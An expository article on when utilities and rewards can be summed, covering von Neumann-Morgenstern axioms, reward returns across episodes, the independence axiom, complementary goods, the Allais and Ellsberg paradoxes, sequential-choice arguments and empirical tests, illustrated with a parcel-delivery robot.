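# When utilities and rewards can be added: separate goods, time steps and training episodes

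## What is being added: outcomes, goods, time steps and episodes

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results are uncertain. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical feedback on its actions. Both fields express the worth of a choice as a sum, but the terms of the sum vary. They may correspond to possible outcomes, of which only one will happen, to goods that a person has at the same time, to successive time steps of one task, or to repeated attempts at the task, called episodes. An argument that justifies addition in one of these cases does not justify it in another.

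A wheeled robot that carries parcels from a depot to offices on a large campus can illustrate outcomes, goods, time steps and episodes. Its owner cares whether the parcels arrive, how late they are and whether the robot survives the trip.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is a full description of what happens, including everything the chooser cares about. "The parcel arrives" is not an outcome if the owner cares whether it arrives late. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, exactly one of which occurs. For example, sending the robot across the courtyard is a lottery if it has a 0.9 chance of delivering the parcel on time and a 0.1 chance of tipping over and losing it.

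Write A ≽ B when the chooser likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B when she is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The standard conditions on such preferences go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on game theory of 1944. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state them as four axioms:

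1. Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The owner can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her preferences do not run in a circle.
3. Independence: for any A, B and C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same C into both options, at the same probability, leaves their order alone.
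4. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p between 0 and 1, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.

Critics of the theory most often attack the independence axiom. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth condition, reduction, under which a chooser is indifferent between a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries and a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Bowling and colleagues can leave it out because in their notation a mixture of two distributions is itself a distribution.

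By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, called a utility function, with two properties. First, A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Second, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes, u(Σ pᵢhᵢ) = Σ pᵢu(hᵢ), where outcome hᵢ has probability pᵢ. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) formalises the result.

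The owner need not know her utilities beforehand, because they can be derived from her preferences. In the method Schwarz describes, we pick two outcomes, one better than the other, and assign them utilities 1 and 0. Here, an on-time parcel gets 1 and a lost parcel gets 0. To find the utility of a parcel that arrives ten minutes late, we look for the gamble between "on time" and "lost" that the owner finds exactly as good. If that gamble has a 0.8 chance of "on time", the late parcel has utility 0.8. The method also works for outcomes outside the range from 0 to 1. If the owner is indifferent between an on-time parcel for certain and a fair coin toss between a lost parcel and an early one, the early parcel has utility 2, because ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

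The courtyard route now has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. An indoor route on which the parcel always arrives ten minutes late has expected utility 0.8, so an owner who satisfies the axioms sends the robot across the courtyard.

### Why two utilities do not simply add

A utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. If u represents the owner's preferences, so does αu + β for any positive α and any β, and no other function does. The unit and the zero are therefore conventions, as they are for temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so the second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. Ratios between differences are the same on every scale. Whichever of these functions we use for the owner, the gap between a lost parcel and a late one is four times the gap between a late parcel and a punctual one.

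Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change how options rank by expected utility. If we multiply the robot's utilities by 10 and add 5, lost, late and punctual become 5, 13 and 15. The courtyard then scores 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14 and the corridor 13, so the courtyard still ranks higher. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one, the added constant raises each option's expected utility by exactly 5.

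Adding the same constant to every utility can reverse a comparison between a bare sum of utilities and a single utility. Suppose the owner's utility is 3 if only parcel X arrives, 4 if only Y arrives and 6 if only Z arrives. Then 3 + 4 = 7, which is more than 6. Subtracting 5 from every utility leaves her preferences unchanged, but the sum becomes −2 − 1 = −3, which is less than Z's new utility of 1. The comparison reverses because 5 is subtracted twice from the sum and only once from Z's utility, so "X and Y outweigh Z" doesn't describe her preferences.

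Two sums of utilities can be compared if they have equally many terms and all the terms come from one utility function. Bowling and colleagues use this to express, in terms of preference alone, the claim that A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. The claim holds when the chooser is indifferent between ½A + ½D and ½B + ½C. Each of these mixtures is a coin toss, so the first gives the chooser A or D but not both.

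When the terms come from two different utility functions, the ranking of the totals can depend on the units, even if each total has the same number of terms. Say the building manager, who wants quiet corridors, has utilities of 0.2 for the courtyard route and 0.25 for the corridor. Added to the owner's 0.9 and 0.8, these give 1.1 and 1.05, so the courtyard route has the higher total. Multiply the manager's numbers by 10, which only changes the unit, and the totals become 2.9 and 3.3, so the corridor has the higher total. Anyone adding utilities therefore has to choose a common zero and a common unit first, and defend the choice. The total then has a definite size, but it may or may not be the worth of having both things.

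### Policies, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which gives a probability to each action in each state. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives typical examples of rewards in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A robot arm might get +1 for every object it places correctly and a small negative reward for jerky movement. A robot in a maze often gets −1 for every step until it escapes.

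An episode is one run of the agent from a start to an end, after which the environment returns to a standard starting condition. The delivery robot's episode starts when it leaves the depot and ends when it hands over its parcel or breaks down. The engineers then return it to the depot with a full battery. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, where T is the last step. Many objectives also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and define the return as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. If the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step before the delivery and 10 for the step on which it hands over the parcel, a four-step trip has an undiscounted return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. In tasks that never end, a discount factor below 1 keeps the total finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever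 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

Utilities are assigned to whole outcomes, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change which outcome is preferred. Rewards are assigned to single steps, so adding a constant to each one can change the ranking when episodes differ in length. The four-step trip has a return of 7, and a twelve-step detour has a return of −11 + 10 = −1. If we add 2 to every reward, the short trip returns 15 and the detour 23, so an agent that maximises return will take the detour. Sutton and Barto set this as an exercise, alongside one on discounted tasks that never end. In those tasks, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, where γ is the discount factor, and changes no ranking. Bowling and colleagues consider histories of any finite length and find that a per-step reward is unique only up to a positive scale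 factor, which means its unit is arbitrary but its zero is not.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". This wording contains two sums, one over outcomes ("expected value") and one over time steps ("cumulative sum"). Researchers dispute the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three assumptions the field should relax. Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences it fits, without affirming or rejecting it. They need a further axiom, about time, for rewards that depend only on the latest step.

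### Four sums for one robot

Before the robot leaves, the courtyard lottery has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 for its owner. Only one of the two outcomes will happen, and the sum weights the utility of each by its probability. This sum misranks her options if her preferences break one of the axioms or if the outcomes leave out something she cares about.

Suppose the robot now carries two parcels, a printer and its ink cartridge. If both arrive, they are part of the same outcome, so their values aren't weighted by separate probabilities. Suppose also that nothing arriving is worth 0, the printer alone is worth 2 and the cartridge alone is worth 1. Adding the values gives 3, but the owner may well value having both at 10, because the printer can then print. A utility function is additive if it is a sum of separate functions, one for each good, attribute or time step. Addition fails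 when the goods are complements, which are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, or substitutes, which are worth less, like two copies of the same key.

The return is the sum of the rewards over time steps, here three steps at −1 and one at +10. All of these steps happen, in a fixed order, within a single run. The sum gives the wrong value for the run when how much a step is worth depends on what came before it. For example, the robot might earn +1 each time it rings the recipient's bell, even though only the first ring is useful.

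Finally, the engineers train the robot over a hundred episodes. In ninety it returns 7, and in ten it breaks down with a return of −20, so the total is 430 and the average is 4.3. For a fixed number of episodes, the total and the average rank policies in the same order. With enough episodes under an unchanged policy, the average approaches the expected return. This resembles the owner's calculation for the courtyard, but the owner was weighing possibilities for one trip, whereas all hundred of these runs took place. Averaging misleads when the engineers want something from the runs as a group, such as one success in five tries, or when one run changes the conditions of the next.

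A single training objective often stacks these sums. Suppose the engineers score each step as a delivery reward plus a smoothness reward, add the scores along the run and average the runs:

(1/N) Σ over episodes [ Σ over time steps γᵗ⁻¹ (r_delivery + r_smoothness) ]

Here N is the number of episodes and t is the time step. The bracket at the far right adds across two goods, the next sum adds across time steps, and the outermost sum adds across episodes to estimate a sum over outcomes. Each addition needs its own justification, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem justifies only the sum over outcomes.

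### The meanings of "independence"

Writers on all four sums appeal to "independence", and they do not mean the same condition by it.

The independence axiom concerns mixing the same third option into two lotteries. Conjoint independence concerns bundles and does not involve chance. It holds when the preference between two bundles does not depend on the components they share. If the owner would rather receive the printer than a desk lamp when the day's mail comes with either, she would also rather receive the printer when no mail comes. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) lists other names for this condition, including "preferential independence" and "strong separability". The book chapter *Separability* uses "separability" more broadly, for any independence that justifies judging one part of an option while setting the rest aside.

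Additive independence holds when the chooser's ranking of lotteries over bundles depends only on the separate probabilities of each component, not on how the components are paired. An owner whose preferences meet this condition does not care whether the printer and the cartridge tend to arrive on the same day, as long as each one's chance of arriving stays the same.

Statistical independence concerns probabilities and implies nothing about value. The printer and the cartridge may travel on separate robots that break down independently, but they are still worth far more together. Conversely, two considerations can be correlated and still count separately. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines someone who compares two flats by adding up pros and cons. The suburban flat scores 0 and the central one −2. Adding lines for "short commute" and "can get up later" makes the central flat win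 by the same margin, but those lines count its good location again, so they do not belong in the sum. Location and cost may well be strongly correlated, but they are separate things to care about, so each deserves its own line.

The full labels (independence axiom, conjoint independence, additive independence, statistical independence) distinguish these conditions, and "additive utility" refers to the sum itself. In older texts, however, "independence of utilities" can mean additive utility. Fishburn and Wakker point out that Paul Samuelson used it this way in 1947, as did most economists of the time.

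## The independence axiom and the objection from complementary goods

If someone prefers A to B, the independence axiom requires them to prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same probabilities. Complementary goods seem to refute this. Ann prefers an apple to a left shoe, because a single shoe is useless to her. But if she also gets a right shoe, she prefers the left shoe to the apple, because it completes the pair. Adding a right shoe to both options has reversed her preference. Almost everyone has similar preferences about printers and ink or locks and keys, so if the axiom forbade such preferences, expected utility theory would fit almost nobody.

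Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for the apple, 0 for either shoe alone, 10 for the pair, and 1 for the apple together with a right shoe. The axiom concerns her choice between two coin tosses. The first gives her the apple on heads and the right shoe on tails, so its expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The second gives her the left shoe on heads and the right shoe on tails, so its expected utility is 0. Ann prefers the first toss, just as she prefers the apple to the left shoe.

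She gets only one item whichever toss she picks. The order reverses only if we misread "½ left shoe + ½ right shoe" as a parcel with both shoes in it. That parcel is worth 10, while a parcel with the apple and a right shoe is worth 1. The mistake is easy to make because the plus sign means "or else" in a lottery, rather than "and" as it does in a shopping list.

HET Website's *The Early Debates* makes the same point with two travel agencies. One gives its customers a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London, and a customer who prefers Paris goes to the first. Both agencies then introduce a 20% chance that she will receive vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but no customer gets both, so the change gives her no reason to switch.

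Before applying the axiom, we have to check whether the chooser could end up with both things in the mixture. If she could, the combination is a separate outcome and needs its own utility.

### Two tickets in one hand

Complementarity does matter when Ann holds two lottery tickets at once. Suppose one ticket has a ½ chance of winning a left shoe and the other has a ½ chance of winning a right shoe. Each ticket alone is worth 0 to her, but their value together depends on the probability that both win.

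| Link between the tickets | Chance of a pair | Expected utility of holding both |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate, independent draws | ¼ | 2.5 |
| One draw in which both win or both lose | ½ | 5 |
| One draw in which exactly one wins | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the lottery "half left shoe, half right shoe" again. The other rows include outcomes where Ann owns a pair, and expected utility theory counts those outcomes at their full value of 10.

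Ann can now exchange her left-shoe ticket for an apple ticket, which also has a probability of ½. If she has no other ticket, she accepts, because 0.5 is more than 0. If she also holds the right-shoe ticket, exchanging still gives her a total of 0.5, since an apple is worth 1 with or without a right shoe. Keeping the left-shoe ticket gives her 10 times the chance of a pair, so she keeps it whenever that chance exceeds 0.05. The right-shoe ticket can therefore reverse her preference between the other two. The independence axiom doesn't forbid this, because Ann holds the right-shoe ticket in addition to one of the others. Whether she can value the tickets separately and add the values depends on other conditions, such as conjoint independence.

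A rule that ignores the link between the goods can violate the independence axiom. Selden (2013), in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, considers a chooser who rates lotteries over two goods, say milk and wine, by multiplying the expected square root of one quantity by the expected square root of the other. One coin toss yields either 1 unit of each good or 4 of milk and 0.25 of wine, so its rating is 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. Another yields either 1 of milk and 2.56 of wine or 2.25 of milk and 0.04 of wine, so its rating is 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125. The chooser is indifferent between them. If we mix each toss, at a probability of one half, with a sure bundle of 0.25 units of each good, the ratings become 0.625 and 0.6125. The chooser now prefers the first mixture, which violates the axiom.

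This rule wrongly pairs the milk from heads with the wine from tails. That would be correct if the milk and wine were drawn independently, but here a single coin decides both. A chooser who multiplies the square roots within each outcome and then takes the expectation rates the two tosses at 1 and 0.95. After the mixing she rates them at 0.625 and 0.6, so their ranking is unchanged. Selden's rule does satisfy the independence axiom for lotteries over one good with the other fixed. To extend the axiom to lotteries over both goods, Selden adds a condition called coherence, under which replacing the bundles in a lottery with equally good bundles, at the same probabilities, leaves the lottery equally good.

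### Samuelson's conversion and the exchange of 1952

Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with complementary goods in one sentence, writing that the two alternatives in a mixture are "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". They didn't list independence among their axioms. As Fishburn and Wakker explain, von Neumann and Morgenstern defined mixing on classes of equally good lotteries instead of on the lotteries themselves. This definition works only if replacing one lottery in a mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good, which is a form of the independence axiom.

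Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utilities with physical quantities such as mass. If we join two objects and then swap one for another of equal mass, the total mass stays the same. Measurements support this claim about mass, but Fishburn and Wakker note that experiments on risk have found many violations of the matching claim about preferences.

Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation noticed the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people read his paper. Jacob Marschak and John Nash each published the independence condition in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern still wondered why the condition seemed to be missing from their work until 1952, when the French economist Edmond Malinvaud explained how their construction already contained it.

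Paul Samuelson was among the harshest early critics of expected utility theory. Moscati (2016) reports in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* that Samuelson wrote three papers against the axioms between mid-April and early May 1950, and corresponded with Marschak, the statistician Leonard Savage and the economist Milton Friedman from May to September. By 1952, Samuelson firmly supported the theory.

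Accounts differ on what changed Samuelson's mind. A blog post based on Moscati's article, *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), credits a sentence in one of Savage's letters. Savage wrote that any sane person prefers action II to action I if II never has a worse consequence and has a better one in some possible event. Fishburn and Wakker say that Savage first persuaded Samuelson with a book-making argument, which shows that a person with the wrong preferences will accept a set of bets that loses money overall. That summer, Samuelson found an argument he thought better. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), he attributed his conversion to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

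Savage's sentence can mean two things. If the consequences are final prizes, it rules out only options that are worse than an alternative in some events and better in none, and a person can avoid all of those and still violate the independence axiom. If a consequence can itself be a lottery, the sentence implies the axiom. Suppose a person picks A or B, then tosses a coin. She gets her pick on heads and C on tails. If she prefers A to B, picking A is better on heads and no worse on tails, so she must prefer the mixture of A and C to the mixture of B and C.

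Savage also learned from the correspondence. He and Friedman had claimed in 1948 that a weaker pair of conditions on mixtures was enough for expected utility, but Samuelson persuaded him that the theory needs the full independence axiom.

The argument reached a wider audience in October 1952, when *Econometrica* (volume 20, issue 4) printed a discussion by Herman Wold, G. L. S. Shackle and Savage titled "Ordinal Preferences or Cardinal Utility?", followed by a contribution from Alan Manne and Abraham Charnes, Samuelson's paper and a one-page note by Malinvaud. According to Selden, Wold's example involved lottery tickets that entitle their holder to weekly quantities of milk and wine. Samuelson replied that a coin comes up either heads or tails, so the prize on one side can't contaminate the prize on the other. Milk and wine may complement each other when one ticket supplies both, but the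 prizes of two different tickets can't if only one ticket pays out.

The title of Manne and Charnes's paper pairs "Gasoline Blends" with "Probability Mixtures." The gasolines in a blend are in the tank together and can interact, so the blend's octane rating need not be the weighted average of theirs. When a coin toss decides between two gasolines, only one goes into the tank, so they cannot interact.

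An editorial note in that issue attributed the independence axiom to Samuelson, although Marschak and Nash had published it two years earlier. Several later writers repeated the error.

Mutual exclusiveness answers the shoe objection because goods that never coexist can't be used together. But it doesn't prove the axiom, since a chooser might still care about something that belongs to the lottery as a whole, such as whether it guarantees her a minimum. The objections that remained after 1952 are of this kind.

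### Coarse descriptions of outcomes

Some apparent violations arise because the description of an outcome leaves out something the chooser cares about. Suppose Ben will receive a prize in two months. He can prepare for a trip in the meantime by booking leave and buying equipment, but the preparations are wasted if the prize is a laptop. His utilities are as follows.

| Prize | If he has prepared for a trip | If he has not |
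|---|---|---|
| Trip to Peru | 10 | 6 |
| Trip to Norway | 8 | 4 |
| Laptop | 7 | 9 |

If Ben knows what he will get, he prefers the laptop, at 9, to Norway, at 8. If each prize is instead mixed with an equal chance of Peru, he does best to prepare in both cases. Preparing gives him ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 = 8.5 with Peru or the laptop, and ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9 with Peru or Norway. He therefore prefers the mixture with Norway, which seems to clearly violate the independence axiom.

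The violation of independence disappears once the outcomes include his preparations. He first compared Norway with a laptop and no wasted preparations. In the mixture, the laptop comes with wasted preparations, and he ranks that outcome below a trip to Norway for which he is ready. Whenever a chooser can act between accepting a lottery and learning its result, the lottery is worth the highest expected utility that any of the available actions would give. The expected utility of each action is linear in the probabilities, but the maximum over actions generally is not, so preferences will appear to violate independence if the outcomes list only the prizes and omit the action.

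HET Website gives a similar example involving feelings. The travel agencies now offer a 20% chance of seeing a film set in Paris in place of the ticket. A customer of the Paris agency who gets the film may be disappointed at missing Paris as she watches it, which a customer of the London agency would not be. Someone may therefore prefer the London agency even though she would rather go to Paris than London. Here too, "the film" covers two different outcomes, one of which includes disappointment.

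Both cases break the rule that an outcome must include everything the chooser cares about. The economist Kenneth Arrow also stated this rule. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that without it, preferences would appear to change with the context.

A defender of the axiom can also take finer description too far. She could label every prize with the lottery it came from, so that "$0 from gamble 2" and "$0 from gamble 3" count as different outcomes. No two lotteries would then have a prize in common, and no choice could break the axiom. But the utilities would be useless, because we couldn't use a chooser's answers about one lottery to predict her answers about another.

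A new distinction therefore needs evidence other than the choice it is supposed to explain. Ben's distinction clearly has such evidence, since he would pay to avoid wasting his preparations even if nobody had asked him about lotteries. To check whether disappointment explains a choice, we can replace the chooser's own prizes with donations to a charity she values and make sure she never learns which donation the charity received. If she still makes the same choices, her own disappointment isn't the reason.

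### The Allais choices

The best-known objection to the axiom comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who presented it at a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson, 2020) states the objection in dollars, whereas Allais used prizes of 100 and 500 million francs.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
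| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. No utility function fits both preferences. The first two gambles have the same prize in the 89% column, so it cancels from the comparison, and preferring gamble 1 requires

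0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u($0).

Gambles 3 and 4 also share their last column. Once that column cancels, preferring gamble 4 requires the reverse of the same inequality.

According to an anecdote on the HET Website, Savage himself made the choices that the independence axiom forbids when Allais first showed him the example. Mongin (2019) argues that Allais meant the example as a claim about what is rational, in an unusual sense, because he cared more about whether the person choosing was rational than about whether the choices were. Decision theorists did not generally use the example as empirical evidence against the axiom until the late 1970s.

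Fishburn and Wakker give a second pattern, which doesn't involve a shared column. Many people prefer $100 million for certain to a 98% chance of $500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of $500 million to a 1% chance of $100 million. The second pair divides every chance in the first by 100 and adds a 99% chance of $0 to both options. Mixing in the same $0 reverses the preference, even though nobody can receive two of the prizes together, as with the shoes in a single lottery.

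Marschak's triangle diagram from 1950 shows what the two patterns have in common. For three prizes, plot the probability of the worst on the horizontal axis and the probability of the best on the vertical one. The middle prize has whatever probability is left. For an expected-utility maximiser, the lines that connect equally good lotteries are straight and have the slope

[u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(middle)].

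This slope does not depend on the probabilities, so the lines are parallel everywhere. People who make the Allais choices have steeper lines near the corner where the middle prize is certain, because there they demand a larger added chance of the best prize for each added chance of the worst. Allais explained these choices by proposing that a lottery's worth depends on the variance of its utilities as well as their mean.

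Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends such preferences as rational. In her theory, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p). Here p is the probability of getting at least that much, and the function r expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. A cautious chooser might have r(p) = p², which gives uncertain improvements less weight than expected utility does.

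Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². Gamble 1 is worth 1. Gamble 2 has a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and gamble 4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. Gamble 1 is therefore preferred to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, which are the Allais preferences. In both pairs, the riskier gamble's chance of $5 million adds 0.01, but its chance of at least $1 million is one percentage point lower. That reduction subtracts 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%.

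This calculation doesn't assume that the chooser could hold exclusive prizes together. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, the other standard challenge to the axiom, shows even more clearly that exclusive events can matter jointly. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". A ball can't be both black and yellow, but the two colours together have a known chance of two in three, while the chance of either one alone is unknown. A chooser who dislikes unknown chances therefore has a reason to want both colours in her bet. Samuelson's argument from mutual exclusiveness doesn't address that reason, so defenders of the axiom have to show that the reason is a bad one.

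*Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) treats the dispute between Allais and Savage as one about two other conditions, transitivity and reduction. Someone could accept Savage's argument about a coin toss that leads to further lotteries and still make the Allais choices, as long as she denies that the two-stage lottery is as good as a single lottery with the same overall chance of each outcome.

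### Arguments from sequences of choices

Gustafsson argues that the Allais preferences are irrational because they lead a chooser to a plan that is worse by her own lights. Suppose Carla has these preferences, and holds them firmly enough to keep them even if she must pay $1,000, whatever happens, for the gamble she likes better. Someone tosses a fair coin and offers her a choice after it lands:

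- On heads, she can have gamble 1 for a fee of $1,000, or gamble 2 for free.
- On tails, she can have gamble 4 for a fee of $1,000, or gamble 3 for free.

If Carla follows her preferences, she pays the $1,000 fee in both cases. Before the toss, this plan gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus the fee. Never paying gives her the same chances of the same prizes without the fee. She prefers that plan before the toss but departs from it afterwards, whichever way the coin lands.

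The argument has four premises. The first is that a strict preference survives some small worsening of the preferred option, which makes the fee possible. The second is that a rational person doesn't follow a plan at any point where she prefers the prospects of another available plan. The third, a dominance principle, is that she prefers one prospect to another if their outcomes can be paired off with equal probabilities and the first prospect has the better outcome in every pair. The fourth is that rational preferences don't force anyone to violate the other requirements in any possible situation. The dominance principle doesn't assume that the Allais preferences are wrong, and Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts an even stronger version of it.

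The argument supports a weaker condition than the axiom in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. This condition rules out reversing a preference between two mixtures when the part they share changes from one prize to another, as it does in the 89% column. Carla's four gambles don't show that she prefers A to B and then reverses when C is added to both, because she might be indifferent between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which are what remain of the gambles without the 89% column. Gustafsson has similar arguments for the stronger forms of independence, which also rule out, for example, preferring A to B while being indifferent between their mixtures, but those arguments need notably stronger premises.

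A related argument concerns free information. Suppose Carla can find out, before she chooses, whether the 89% event has happened. If it has, her choice makes no difference. If it hasn't, she faces $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Someone with the values in the calculation above would take the chance of $5 million, because (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 is more than 1. If Carla would too, then in the first pair the information leaves her with gamble 2, although she would have picked gamble 1 without it, so she would pay not to find out. If she would take the certain million instead, the same thing happens in the second pair, where the information leaves her with gamble 3, although she would have picked gamble 4 without it.

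An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem if the information is free and doesn't change the outcomes. Choosing the best action after each message gives her at least as much expected utility as fixing one action for all messages.

Both arguments assume that Carla decides afresh at each point, considering only what can still happen. Edward McClennen rejected that assumption in his 1990 theory of resolute choice. A resolute chooser compares complete plans at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out, even if a later step no longer looks best on its own. She never adopts the plan of paying the fee in both cases, since a cheaper plan gives her the same chances. She can also listen to free information and still follow her plan.

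Being resolute can require Carla to take a gamble that she values less than the alternative. Under Buchak's theory, ignoring the fee, the plans "gambles 1 and 4" and "gambles 2 and 3" are each worth 0.305 before the coin toss. "Gambles 2 and 4" is worth about 0.307, and "gambles 1 and 3" about 0.308. The resolute Carla therefore adopts "gambles 1 and 3". If the coin lands tails, she must take gamble 3, worth 0.0121 to her by itself, over gamble 4, worth 0.02. Her reason is the certain million she would have had if the coin had landed heads, which is no longer possible.

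Under Gustafsson's second premise, Carla's choice is irrational because she knowingly takes the prospect she likes less. McClennen's followers answer that she is carrying out the plan she likes most. If they are right that outcomes which can no longer happen may still count, the arguments from sequences don't establish independence. Their answer also assumes that Carla can keep to a plan against her later preferences. Theorists of "sophisticated" choice recommend that a chooser who can't do this foresee her own choices, but in the coin-toss case she will still pay the fee unless she can also bind herself before the toss.

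### Testing the axiom on a finite set of choices

Nobody can observe a person's preferences over every possible lottery. A practical test starts from a list of recorded choices and looks for a utility function that fits them all. Each outcome gets an unknown utility. If the person chose lottery A over lottery B, with probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ for outcome i, the utilities must satisfy

Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) uᵢ > 0.

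Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, we can replace "> 0" with "≥ 1" and use linear programming to look for a solution. If the person was indifferent, the sum must equal 0. If there is no solution, we can multiply some of the inequalities by positive numbers and add them to get a contradiction. For the Allais choices, we can add the two inequalities without rescaling them, and all the probabilities cancel to leave 0 > 0.

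Checking each listed axiom for direct violations isn't an adequate substitute. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot chooses among three routes.

| Route | On time | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| R | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| S | 10% | 80% | 10% |

She prefers P to R, P to S, and a late parcel to a lost one. Checking these preferences against each axiom separately reveals no violation. They don't form a cycle, and no two of them have the form that the independence axiom compares, in which one pair of options is the other pair mixed with a common third option.

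But no expected-utility function fits her answers. Set the utility of a punctual parcel at 1, a lost one at 0 and a late one at m. Preferring P to R requires 0.3 + 0.3m > 0.5, so m must be more than ⅔. Preferring P to S requires 0.3 + 0.3m > 0.1 + 0.8m, so m must be less than 0.4. If P is better than both R and S, then by independence and transitivity it is also better than a coin toss between them, a lottery she never saw. That toss has a 30% chance of a punctual parcel, a 40% chance of a late one and a 30% chance of a lost one. But it differs from P only by moving 10 percentage points of probability from "lost" to "late", which by her own preferences makes it better than P.

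A single contradiction may mean only that the owner misread a question. It helps to ask each question more than once, in a different order, and to find the smallest number of answers we would have to discard for a utility function to fit the rest. If discarding one answer out of forty is enough, a mistake is the more likely explanation. But contradictions that recur every time we ask Allais-type questions suggest that the owner's preferences violate the axiom.

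A short list of choices can also pass too easily, since a single choice between two different lotteries always fits some utility function. A question tests the axiom only if one of its possible answers would leave no value of m that fits all the choices. After the owner has chosen P over R, m must be above ⅔. Suppose we then offer her a choice between a parcel that is certain to be late and a gamble with an 80% chance of a punctual parcel and a 20% chance of a lost one. If she takes the late parcel, m is above 0.8, and if she takes the gamble, m is between ⅔ and 0.8. Both answers are consistent with her first choice, so this question measures m without testing the axiom. A choice between P and S does test it, because no value of m would fit if she preferred P.

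## How to test whether the values of separate goods can be added

An outcome may include several goods at once, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't imply that its utility is a sum of one number for each good. To find out whether it is, we first ask the chooser about sure bundles, where she knows exactly what she will get. If her answers rule out a sum, we can stop, because utilities that add under risk also add for sure bundles. If her answers fit a sum, we still have to ask her about lotteries over bundles.

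### Sure bundles and conjoint independence

The owner in the earlier example values a printer alone at 2, an ink cartridge alone at 1 and both together at 10. She ranks the four possible bundles, from worst to best, as nothing, the cartridge, the printer and both. Giving the printer 2 points and the cartridge 1 produces totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is the same ranking. As long as these are the only goods, her choices between bundles she is certain to get won't show that the printer and cartridge are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

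Suppose a third good, a desk lamp, adds 5 to the value of any bundle. Without a cartridge, the owner prefers the lamp, at 5, to the printer, at 2. If both bundles also include a cartridge, she prefers the printer, at 10, to the lamp, at 6. Her preference between lamp and printer depends on a good that both bundles share, which violates conjoint independence. No assignment of points to the separate goods can reproduce both choices, because the lamp would need more points than the printer for the first choice and fewer for the second.

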